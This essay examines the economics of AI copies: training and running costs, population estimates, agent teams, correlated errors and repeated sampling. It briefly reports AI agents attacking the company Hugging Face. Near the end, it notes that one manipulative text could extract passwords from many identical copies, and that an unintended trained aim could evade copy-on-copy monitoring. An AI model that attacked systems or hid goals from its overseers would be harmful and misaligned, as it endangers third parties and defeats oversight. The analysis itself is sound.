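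Fixed memory has some advantages for an employer. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) describes how someone could copy an emulated brain while it is rested and motivated, then go back to that copy whenever the current one gets tired. Language models already work this way, since the thousandth conversation of the day begins with the same weights as the first.

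### Making a competent mind

Sotala estimates that a person needs two to three decades before they can work productively, depending on the job. According to the 2010 figures he cites, raising a child in the United States cost families between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, excluding state spending on schools. Research on child development suggests that children hear up to about 100 million words by age 13. A keen reader might reach 300 million by 20.

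Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models (2025) on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words. This is 90,000 times the keen reader's 300 million. A person reading non-stop at the normal speed for non-fiction would need about 216,000 years to read them.

The gap in computing is smaller. If the brain does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, as Erdil assumed, it does about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> in 20 years. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or about 800 times as many, to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. A company can do this in a few months by using tens of thousands of chips at once.

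| | A person | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 to 30 years | Months |
| Words | About 300 million | About 27 trillion |
| Operations | About 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | About 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Money | About $250,000 | About $1 billion |

The last figure is a rough estimate for 2026. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) calculated that the chips and electricity for GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, and that the cost of such runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, a run three and a half years after GPT-4's release would cost about $860 million. The investment firm BOND quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in mid-2024 that models then cost about $100 million to train, that some already in training cost closer to $1 billion, and that $10 billion runs could start in 2025.

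The final training run is also only part of a model's cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* says that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Much of that money pays for serving customers, so nobody outside the companies can say exactly what one model costs. But several billion dollars is a reasonable guess for a leading model, including the failed experiments.

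The ratio of computing used in training to computing used in running is also far higher for language models than for people. A person who has learned for 20 years has used 20 years of their brain's computing. One copy of a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token and writes 50 tokens a second would have to run for about 1.6 million years to use as much computing as Grok 4's training. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* estimates that the ratio is about ten million times higher for language models than for brains, and offers no good explanation for the difference. If developers found a way to train models with as little computing as a brain uses to learn, a small company or a hobbyist might be able to afford it, and a government could no longer control AI by watching a few large data centres.

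### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each example. Comparing word counts exaggerates the human lead, because people also learn from what they see, hear and touch. LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes through the eyes, some 50 times the amount of text used to train the largest language models of the time. But people who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason well with far less sensory input. Evolution also prepared the human brain to learn, although the human genome is under a gigabyte and could not contain much knowledge. And a model learns more from its text than a person would, including dozens of languages and most of medicine and law. Even so, models seem to need many more examples than people to learn any one thing through training.

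Developers could therefore run out of text. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of public human text are worth training on, and that developers would run out between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* predicts that finding enough data will be difficult but possible, with the help of images, video and text generated by models.

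The human lead matters more in jobs where examples are rare. There have been few nuclear crises, few pandemics and few wars between countries with modern drones, and each one differed from the last. If AI needed thousands of examples to get good at something, people would stay ahead in the situations where losing control would be most serious. This is a real argument against premise 3, that practical advantages add up to power that rivals humanity's.

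The contrast with humans is weaker than it used to be, because models can also learn inside the context window, where they need far fewer examples. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. OpenAI chose that quotation, and the model did far worse on the standard harness, but a model that needed thousands of tries per level could not have achieved this result.

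Learning from unfamiliar documents may be harder. *CL-bench* (2026), a test from Tencent and Fudan University, gives models new material, such as the rules of an invented system or a long technical manual, and sets tasks that depend on it. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, completed 23.7% of the tasks. The marking is strict and much better models have appeared since, but the models tested often failed to apply the material even though everything they needed was in the context window.

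A person who learned Kalamang would probably still know some of it a year later, while Gemini retained none of it after the session ended. The human lead in sample efficiency is now clearest in this kind of lasting learning. A company could partly make up for the difference with quantity. A million copies that each work for one day gather more than 2,700 years of experience, and a model trained on all of it could learn a lot even if it learned very little from each example. The company would need customers' permission to use the records and some way to tell which jobs had gone well.

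### One training run, many copies

If a company spends $1 billion training a model and runs a million copies of it, each copy's share of the cost is $1,000. A new copy needs only, in Sotala's words, "access to the hardware required to run it". In a hospital that has trained a thousand surgeons, the next one still takes just as many years to train. Textbooks and recorded lectures spread part of the cost of teaching over many students, but every student still has to read and practise.

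| Number of copies | Share of a $1 billion run | Share of a $10 billion programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 4,000 | $250,000 | $2.5 million |
| 1 million | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 million | $10 | $100 |

If a $1 billion model runs as only 4,000 copies, training costs $250,000 per copy, as much as raising a child. This comparison slightly favors AI, because a person may use their education for 40 years, while a company may replace its model after one. Spread over 40 years, $250,000 comes to $6,250 a year. A $1 billion model that lasts a year costs less than that per copy only if there are more than 160,000 copies. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run tens of millions of frontier-model agents at once. With that many copies, training would still cost much less per worker than raising a person.

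The argument often leaves out what each copy costs to run. At Claude Opus 4.6's ordinary long-input price of $37.50 per million output tokens, a copy that wrote 50 tokens a second would cost $6.75 an hour, or about $59,000 for a year without breaks, before any charge for the text it reads. This is the price to customers, so it includes Anthropic's profit and some of its training costs. Even so, a million such copies would cost about $59 billion a year, and the $1 billion for training would be a small part of the total.

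Because every copy shares the training, a company can save money overall by spending more on training to make each copy cheaper to run. It can train a smaller model for longer than usual, or train a small model on the answers of a larger one (distillation). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training can reduce the computing needed for each use by a factor of about ten. If the company in the example increased its training budget from $1 billion to $10 billion, its running costs would fall from $59 billion to between $6 billion and $19 billion, and its total costs would fall by at least half. The same small saving on each hour of work could not justify spending ten times as much on one person's education, because it would apply only to that person's hours.

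### Increasing returns

In Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that this trade-off gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that twice the resources produce more than twice the output. Let *T* be the computing used for training and *I* the computing used to run copies. The argument makes two assumptions. With a fixed model, twice as many copies do twice as much work. And a company can multiply training by some factor *x*, divide running by *x*<sup>*c*</sup>, and still get the same output. Together these assumptions imply that output is proportional to

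*I* × *T*<sup>*c*</sup>

Epoch's earlier work suggested that *c* is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Suppose *c* is 1 and a company uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations for training and the same number for running copies of the model. Doubling the operations for running doubles the output because the company has twice as many copies. Doubling the operations for training also doubles the output, because each copy does more with the same computing. Doubling both gives four times the output for twice the total computing. If *c* is 0.5, the lower end of the estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, doubling both gives about 2.8 times the output.

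Human economies may also have increasing returns. Twice as many people can do twice as much work with existing technology, and they include twice as many inventors to improve it. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this, and argue that AI would benefit from invention in the same way and also from shared training. So if the argument is convincing for people, it should be more convincing for AI.

They then imagine an economy in which AI makes computer chips and uses all of them for training or for making more chips. Each time the number of chips doubles, training eventually doubles too, and the growth rate rises by a factor of 2<sup>*c*</sup>. If *c* is 1, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so growth keeps accelerating. In this model, chips never wear out, and making them takes no factories or materials. Erdil and Besiroglu call such assumptions unrealistic and use the model only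 to show the direction in which shared training affects growth.

The trade-off cannot continue indefinitely. Producing a token must take at least about one operation, for example, so at some point more training stops reducing the compute needed to run a model. In practice, even a combination of methods typically works over only a few orders of magnitude. Erdil and Besiroglu show that returns still increase, up to some maximum amount of training, even if the trade-off holds only while training and running compute stay within a certain ratio of each other. The first assumption is more doubtful, because a second million copies may do less useful work than the first million if there are only so many jobs to do or if the copies get in each other's way. The essay also assumes stable prices, but a company that produced four times as much software would probably have to sell it for less.

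### Price per token and price per job

If running costs matter more than training costs, how cheap AI becomes depends mainly on how fast running costs fall. Estimates of that rate differ widely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But models differ in how much they write before they answer, so a model with a lower price per token can still cost more per answer.

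*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the price of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the price of a token by the number of tokens each model used. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Better algorithms accounted for about a factor of three a year, and cheaper hardware and stronger competition accounted for the rest. Prices fell faster for higher scores. On GPQA Diamond, they fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores and 1.7 for the lowest.

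Over the same period, the price of running the newest and best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as a given level of ability became much cheaper, because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running one of its models on an early version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the improvement over time on GPQA Diamond with higher spending.

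Emberson and Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance, with any model, reasoning setting and token budget, has fallen even faster, by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. Epoch AI concluded in September 2026 that AI was getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives much lower figures. It combines 21,024 listed prices with a scale of ability based on 64 benchmarks to estimate how the price per token changed for a model of constant quality. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, a factor of only 1.7. Companies rarely cut the price of a model they already sell, so nearly all of the fall came from better new models at similar prices. The price fell in steps, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano appeared,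 with no measurable fall in the first seven months of 2026.

Zhu's estimate depends on how far apart the models are in ability, which benchmarks don't measure reliably. Six of the ten benchmarks used to put the models on a common scale behaved differently for newer models, possibly because those models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six left the models in almost exactly the same order, but under one common statistical method it reduced the estimated yearly fall in the cost of a given level of ability from 59% to about 32%.

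Zhu could not tell whether the price of a completed job, adjusted for quality, had risen or fallen, because the three ways of calculating it gave conflicting results. This is compatible with the large falls that Emberson and Roodman report. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used per job, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. The data also covered just 14 of the 87 models that had been the cheapest way to reach some level of performance. Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Gundlach and Emberson follow the customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough.

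The switching customer is usually the better guide for the argument about AI. "Human-level" is a fixed standard, so once a model reaches it, the argument depends on how fast the price of the cheapest model that meets it falls. At Gundlach's rates, a job that cost $1,000 when AI could first do it would cost between $1 and $8 three years later. At Zhu's rate it would still cost about $220, if the number of tokens stayed the same. Benchmarks leave out the cost of finding and repeating failed work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that agents still fail about one attempt in three on structured tests, which adds at least half to the cost of each success, plus the cost of checking.

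The first human-level systems might therefore be too expensive for most jobs. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this problem could last, because recent progress depends heavily on longer reasoning, which has to be paid for at every use, whereas the cost of training is shared across all copies. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching any particular level of capability falls so quickly that the problem may not last.

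Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of tasks AI completed successfully with the cost of paying people to do them. Relative to the human cost, AI was no more expensive on longer tasks, although models completed far fewer of these and may have completed only the cheap ones. Redwood also estimated the longest tasks AI could complete at least half the time if spending was capped at a set fraction of the human cost. That length grew as fast with the cap as without it. If this continues, AI will do a job for less money than a person soon after it becomes able to do it.

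## Copies: how many, and how well they work together

A low price per job matters more if millions of workers can do the jobs. The number of copies of a model that can run at once depends on how many chips are available. The chips used for training give a first estimate, because the company can run the finished model on the same tens of thousands of chips once training ends.

### The population formula

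Let *T* be the number of operations that training takes, and *r* the number that one copy needs each second. A year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the computing that trained the model could instead run

*T* / (*r* × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup>)

copies for a year. For a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the answer depends heavily on *r*.

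| Operations per second for one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 16,000 |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 160,000 |
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.6 million |

The high end of this range, 10<sup>15</sup>, is Erdil's rough estimate for the brain, and it makes sense if a human-level machine will need as much computing as a human. The low end, 10<sup>13</sup>, is what a model with 100 billion weights in use needs to write 50 tokens a second. Companies already sell text generated with about that much computing, but the models that write it can't yet do everything a skilled person can. The hundredfold gap between the two populations therefore comes mostly from disagreement about whether human-level AI will be more efficient than a brain.

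The formula also somewhat overestimates the population. Chips running a model spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory, and Epoch AI assumed in 2025 that they use only 5% to 30% of their full capacity. The count of training operations includes only work the chips actually did, so if they are less efficient at running models than at training them, the true population is smaller. A company might also have spent its whole budget on training and have no money left to run copies. That problem would probably be brief, because investors who had paid for a speculative training run would have a much better reason to pay the same amount again once the model worked.

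### Why published estimates differ

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, estimated in 2022 that the developer of the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for a year. He assumed a system built around 2036 that would take 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train and 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second to run each copy. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of work, or about 300 million years. His training run is 2,000 times as large as Grok 4's, and each of his copies needs ten times as much computing as those in the last row of the table, so he gets about 200 times as many copies.

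*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 LessWrong post that collects such estimates, quotes a much lower one of about 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each writing ten words a second. One way to reach that figure is to start with a training run of about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the run lasted four months, the chips did about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. At 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token, the same chips could write 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each.

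This estimate counts the copies that could run at the same time on the training chips, for as long as the company used the chips to run them. Karnofsky counts the copies that could run for a year on the total amount of computing used in training. By his method, the computing used to train GPT-4 could have run only about 95,000 copies, because the training took a third of a year. Two estimates of the number of copies are hard to compare unless both include the period and the speed.

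The number of copies a developer can run also tends to grow as models get larger. Suppose a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much text. Training then takes 100 times as much computing, but each copy needs only ten times as much to run, so the computing used for training can run ten times as many copies. This is the main reason forecasts for later systems involve so many copies.

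### Forecasts and the counts of 2026

In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a hypothetical model he called "GPT-2030". He expected it to process words about five times as fast as a person. He also expected the organisation that trained it to have enough computing power to run copies that could do 1.8 million years of human work in 2.4 months. His range for the amount of work was 0.4 to 10 million years.

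In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats a definition of "powerful AI" from an earlier essay. The resources used to train such a model could run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances could do unrelated jobs or work together as people do, with some groups specially trained for particular tasks. He wrote that millions of instances matched the size of the computing clusters that companies were expected to have by about 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power.

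The leading models of 2026 are close to Steinhardt's figure for speed. GPT-6 Astra produces 2,400 words a minute, about six times the 380 words a minute that Epoch AI uses for human thought. That is below the bottom of Amodei's range. AI 2027 forecast 500 words a second, about 12 times GPT-6 Astra's speed. The forecasts of how many copies there would be look much better.

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models could produce in a day by the number a person uses in a working day. It combined two estimates of OpenAI's output, one based on the company's chips and one on the number of messages its users sent, to get about 19 trillion tokens a day. Someone who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. But the human figure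 is hard to choose, because a model may need more tokens than a person for the same job. On software tasks set by METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for what takes a person an hour. At that rate, OpenAI could have deployed between 2.4 and 24 million digital workers.

Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated that OpenAI could run 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. It also divided OpenAI's computing by the brain's 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which gave only about 100,000. The 7 million figure is more useful because it is based on what the models did with their tokens, not on an estimate of how much computing a brain does. It applies only to tasks that the models could already do.

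A year later the capacity was much larger. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI chips could be made with the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. The supply of this fast memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models. Because agents don't sleep or take weekends off, they could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run, the same chips could support about 1.9 billion agents.

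These are totals for the whole industry, and data centres may take longer to build than the chips. But Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity itself grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. At this rate, the number of agents that could run doubles in less than six months.

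There may not be enough demand for so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that if companies used only a fifth of this computing for paying customers, at current prices, they would earn between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold each year, faster than any company of their size has managed, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless prices fall a long way, many chips may be underused. Anthropic's figure for 2026, roughly 30,000 agents at once, is also a tiny fraction of what the chips could support.

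An agent is also not the same thing as an employee, as Epoch AI found when it tried six models on its own work. The counts show that enough chips for a population like Steinhardt's or Amodei's will soon exist, and arguably already do, but they don't show that the agents running on those chips could do the work of that many employees.

### When each copy thinks for a long time

Models that reason at length before they answer might be too expensive to run in such numbers. In the early ARC-AGI test, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task, so a budget of $1 billion would have paid for about 333,000 tasks. Even on the generous assumption that each task replaced an hour of skilled work, the budget would have bought less than 170 working years. If the first human-level system costs this much to use, its developer will be able to run the equivalent of a few hundred workers, rather than the millions given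 by the formula.

The population formula leaves out this problem because it uses a fixed amount of work per token. If long reasoning multiplies the tokens needed for each job by 100, then 1.6 million copies do only as much work as 16,000 would without it. Epoch AI's estimate of 80 million workers similarly falls to less than a third of that with the number of tokens GPT-5 actually needed.

Falling prices are the best answer to the objection. At the rate Emberson and Roodman measured, a task that costs $3,000 today would cost about $18 in two years. The first human-level systems might be few and expensive for a year or two before they became numerous. This would give people some time to prepare, if they recognised that the systems were human-level.

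Running a thousand copies side by side is another way to spend more computing on a problem, so the money for one long chain of reasoning could instead pay for many short ones. This helps only if many short attempts can replace a long one. If a system reaches human level only when it reasons for a long time, dividing its budget among more copies would produce more but less capable workers.

### What copying allows that hiring does not

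A company that wants a thousand more engineers has to find them, persuade them to leave other jobs, and wait while they learn how things work. The best candidates are rare, so the thousandth engineer is usually weaker than the first. Copies of an AI model are all equally capable. The company can start a thousand copies in the morning and stop them in the evening, without paying for them on days it doesn't need them. The number of chips limits how many copies it can run, and if the chips are already busy, new copies have to displace other work.

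Because copies have identical skill, a company can also use a rare talent in many places at once. If one model becomes the best in the world at finding faults in software, the company that owns it can assign a copy to every program it has, while a human expert of that quality would have to choose which programs to check.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, considers shared learning the more important advantage and has often discussed it since 2023. People cannot copy the connections in their brains. A teacher has to put knowledge into sentences, each carrying perhaps a hundred bits, and the student has to adjust a different brain until it produces similar sentences. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they can exchange weight changes directly.

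Suppose a thousand copies of a model each read a different document and work out how every weight should change to improve their predictions. A program then averages these changes and applies the result to every copy, so each copy's weights reflect all thousand documents even though it has read only one. Developers already train models this way. Hinton compares it to a group of people in which everyone knows whatever any one of them learns.

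An AI model's knowledge can be copied far faster than a person could communicate it. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights could hold about 3.2 trillion bits of knowledge, using the earlier estimate of two bits per weight. A person would need about 10,000 years to pass that on at the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister measured. A file storing each weight as one byte can be sent over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in about two minutes.

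Steinhardt used the same idea in his forecast, estimating that copies of GPT-2030 could gain 2,500 years' worth of human learning in a day if they pooled what they learned. Pooling would also supply the variation that identical copies lack in Henrich's formula, because copies doing different jobs have different experiences.

Developers mostly keep the weights of 2026 models fixed once they are in use, so what one copy discovers reaches the others only if someone includes it in later training. Until then, copies have to share what they know much as people do, by writing notes and messages, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the software company Hugging Face together in July 2026. Agents can still communicate faster than people, since a copy can read a long report in seconds. But their messages leave out much of what the writer knows, because the writer has to decide what the reader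 needs.

### Dividing the work

The counts of agents would mean little if a million of them got in each other's way. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 set-ups, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave a team the same total budget as a single agent, so each member of the team had less to work with. The teams came in four forms:

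- Independent agents worked without talking to each other, and a program joined their answers together without checking them.
- In a centralised team, one agent divided up the job, gave out the parts and checked the results.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents discussed the problem with each other.
- A hybrid team had a leader but also let the members talk among themselves.

| Task | Lowest reported change against a single agent | Highest reported change |
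|---|---|---|
| Analysing companies' finances | +57% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on websites | −35% | +9.2% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Running commands on a computer | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning how to make objects in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Finance was the only clear success. A single agent scored 34.9% and a centralised team 63.1%. The single agent had to search news, official filings and other sources one after another, and did not get far into any of them. A team could give each source to a different member and combine the findings.

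In Minecraft, the single agent scored 56.8%, and every kind of team did much worse. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six pieces of diorite on the grid and made the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check what materials were available, and a third make the wall. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the materials, so only the third agent did anything useful, while the others used up the budget on messages.

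Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to hurt when a single agent already gets more than about 45% of a task right. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of how sequential a task is, because the Minecraft task was both more sequential than the finance task and easier for one agent. Their statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicts the best type of team for 87% of held-out set-ups. The two software tests used 20 problems each, so small differences in their results are weak evidence.

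Mistakes also spread through teams. Kim and colleagues estimate that coordination failures multiplied errors 17.2 times among independent agents, but only 4.4 times when a central agent checked the work, as measured by the extra computing the failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times that of a single agent.

The equal budgets make this a fair test of how to organise a fixed amount of computing, but a poor guide to what someone could do with a million spare copies. An organisation with spare chips would not cut each agent's share when it added another, and would accept some waste to finish a large job sooner. The losses on sequential tasks are a bigger problem for such an organisation, because when each step depends on the one before, most of the extra agents can only wait.

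The number of possible conversations also rises much faster than the number of workers. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and 10,000 agents form about 50 million. Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) described this problem in human teams, warning that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks for the same effect in teams of agents that build web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens when the team had about eight agents. Beyond that, adding agents raised token use both in total and per agent. A larger team could still be useful to a customer who is in a hurry and willing to pay for the extra tokens. Large human organisations cope by putting people in small groups with managers, and agents can do the same, though managers lose information when they summarise it.

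The port of Bun to another programming language, which Genewein and colleagues mention, shows how quickly copies can finish a job that divides well. They ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. If a good programmer could translate and check 500 lines a day, about 100 programmers would have needed the same 11 days, provided they never had to wait for each other. Hiring that many programmers would itself take a company more than 11 days.

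Porting a program suits agents unusually well. The old program already specifies what the new one has to do, so nobody needs to agree on a design. Separate agents can work on many of the files, and the programmers can run the old and new versions on the same tests to see whether the results match. Designing a new product and doing most kinds of research have none of these advantages.

The largest claims about copies concern research. Forecasts of very fast AI progress usually assume that more AI researchers produce at least proportionally more results. Naam gives two examples in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*. In a model by Eth and Davidson, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Chan and colleagues (2026) assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

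Naam thinks the evidence points to much smaller gains. He accepts that many agents can get through separate problems quickly, but finds that adding agents does little to help a team solve harder ones. At OpenAI, tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments grew as a fixed power of tokens, that power would be about 0.1, and doubling the experiments would take about a thousand times the tokens. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since the extra tokens could have gone into better experiments, or the researchers could have lacked the chips to run more.

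Copies of a digital researcher compete with experiments for chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if a digital researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, an AI company should run no copies of it and use the chips to test the ideas the company already has. This is right only if people already have more good ideas than they can test. Copies could still be worth running to write code and analyse results, which take up much of a researcher's day.

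The most impressive use of many agents so far is OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids move. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, a total of around 100 years of uninterrupted work. But Naam points out that we can't tell what the additional agents contributed without knowing how far 100 or 1,000 would have got. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is not sure how much this matters while each new model is so much better than the last.

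Phil Trammell of Epoch AI makes a related point in a July 2026 report. According to Epoch AI's summary, even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well their work can be divided, coordinated and recombined. Trammell calls this ability "parallelization technology" and says that models of an intelligence explosion leave it out. Agents might get better at organising themselves, though, and the teams that Kim and colleagues tested used models that are now old.

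### Shared mistakes

A large group of people can be wiser than its members if they make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

Statisticians can express this with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If *n* workers each estimate something and we average their answers, the average is as reliable as that of

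*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

workers whose errors are unrelated. With a million workers and a correlation of 0.1, the result is 10. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 2. Even a modest correlation therefore removes nearly all the benefit of asking a million copies the same question. It does not matter if they are all doing different jobs, like the agents that translated Bun.

Most measurements compare different models with each other. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that models' wrong answers were related systematically enough to sort the models into families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The rate was 97% for two related models from Meta, and 99.87% for one model from Google and one from the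 company Writer, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

The correlation was higher for more accurate models, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. This suggests that the problem will get worse as models improve. Part of the effect may come from mistakes in the official answers, though. Good models miss fewer questions, so more of their apparent errors may be correct answers marked wrong, and the models would agree on those because they are right.

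*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that correlated errors can limit the benefit of voting. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

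These were 15 different models, and copies of a single model should share even more of their false beliefs. Copies don't always give the same answer, because a model picks its tokens partly at random. Asking several times can therefore catch a slip in arithmetic, but it won't help if the model has learned something false about Colombian law.

If a company uses one copy of a model to check another's work, the checker will notice some slips but is likely to accept the mistakes it would have made itself. Running a program, repeating an experiment or asking a person with a different background works better, because these checks don't depend on the model's judgment. People who went to the same schools and read the same books also share errors. Nobody seems to have compared groups of human experts with groups of models on equal terms.

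Identical copies are also easier to attack. If someone finds a piece of text that tricks one copy into revealing a password, the same text will probably work on a hundred thousand others, whereas a swindler who fools one employee has to start again with the next. Because the copies are identical, a developer can also correct the fault in all of them with one update, which no employer can do with its staff. But if training gives a model an aim that its developers did not intend, every copy will start with that aim, and asking one copy to watch another may not reveal it.

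## When more thinking can replace better thinking

Whether quantity of thinking can make up for quality depends a great deal on whether answers can be checked. If a million copies of an AI share a false belief, a majority vote among them won't reveal it. But if somebody can reliably check each answer, only one copy has to be right.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its tries, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that 60 tries all fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 5%, so at least one of them succeeds about 95% of the time. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

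1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent try, it needs about 3/*p* tries for a 95% chance of solving it at least once. That is 300 tries if it succeeds 1% of the time, and 3 million if it succeeds once in a million. A small *p* is therefore a practical difference, because the model can catch up by working more. The difference is fundamental if *p* is zero, because no number of tries helps.

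In practice *p* is rarely exactly zero, because even guessing has some chance of success. A program that typed symbols at random would eventually type a correct proof of any theorem that has one, and a second program could recognise it. So no difference between minds at proving theorems is fundamental on the strict definition. But if the proof is 500 symbols long and there are 30 symbols to choose from, the number of tries needed has more than 700 digits. The strict definition would call this difference practical, even though nobody could make that many tries. For AI, the useful question is whether *p* is large enough for it to succeed in a feasible number of tries.

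An average success rate also doesn't show how much repeated tries will help. A model that solves 5% of a set of problems may have a 5% chance on each one, in which case 60 tries at each will solve nearly all of them. Or it may solve only the same 5% every time, so that more tries add nothing. Copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge, so the result is usually somewhere between these two cases.

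### Repeated sampling

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured how much models improve when they can try a problem repeatedly. Each model attempted the same problem up to 10,000 times, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. One test consisted of real software bugs, with automatic tests to check whether a fix worked. With one attempt per bug, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of them and the best system of the time fixed 43%. With 250 attempts per bug, the weaker DeepSeek model fixed 56%, surpassing the best system's single-attempt score.

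Repetition could also save money. Five tries by the DeepSeek model repaired 29.6% of the faults for a total of $10.80, while one try by Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 26.7% for $51. This comparison assumes that finished tests are available to pick out the cheaper model's successes. A programmer who has just discovered a fault often has to write those tests first.

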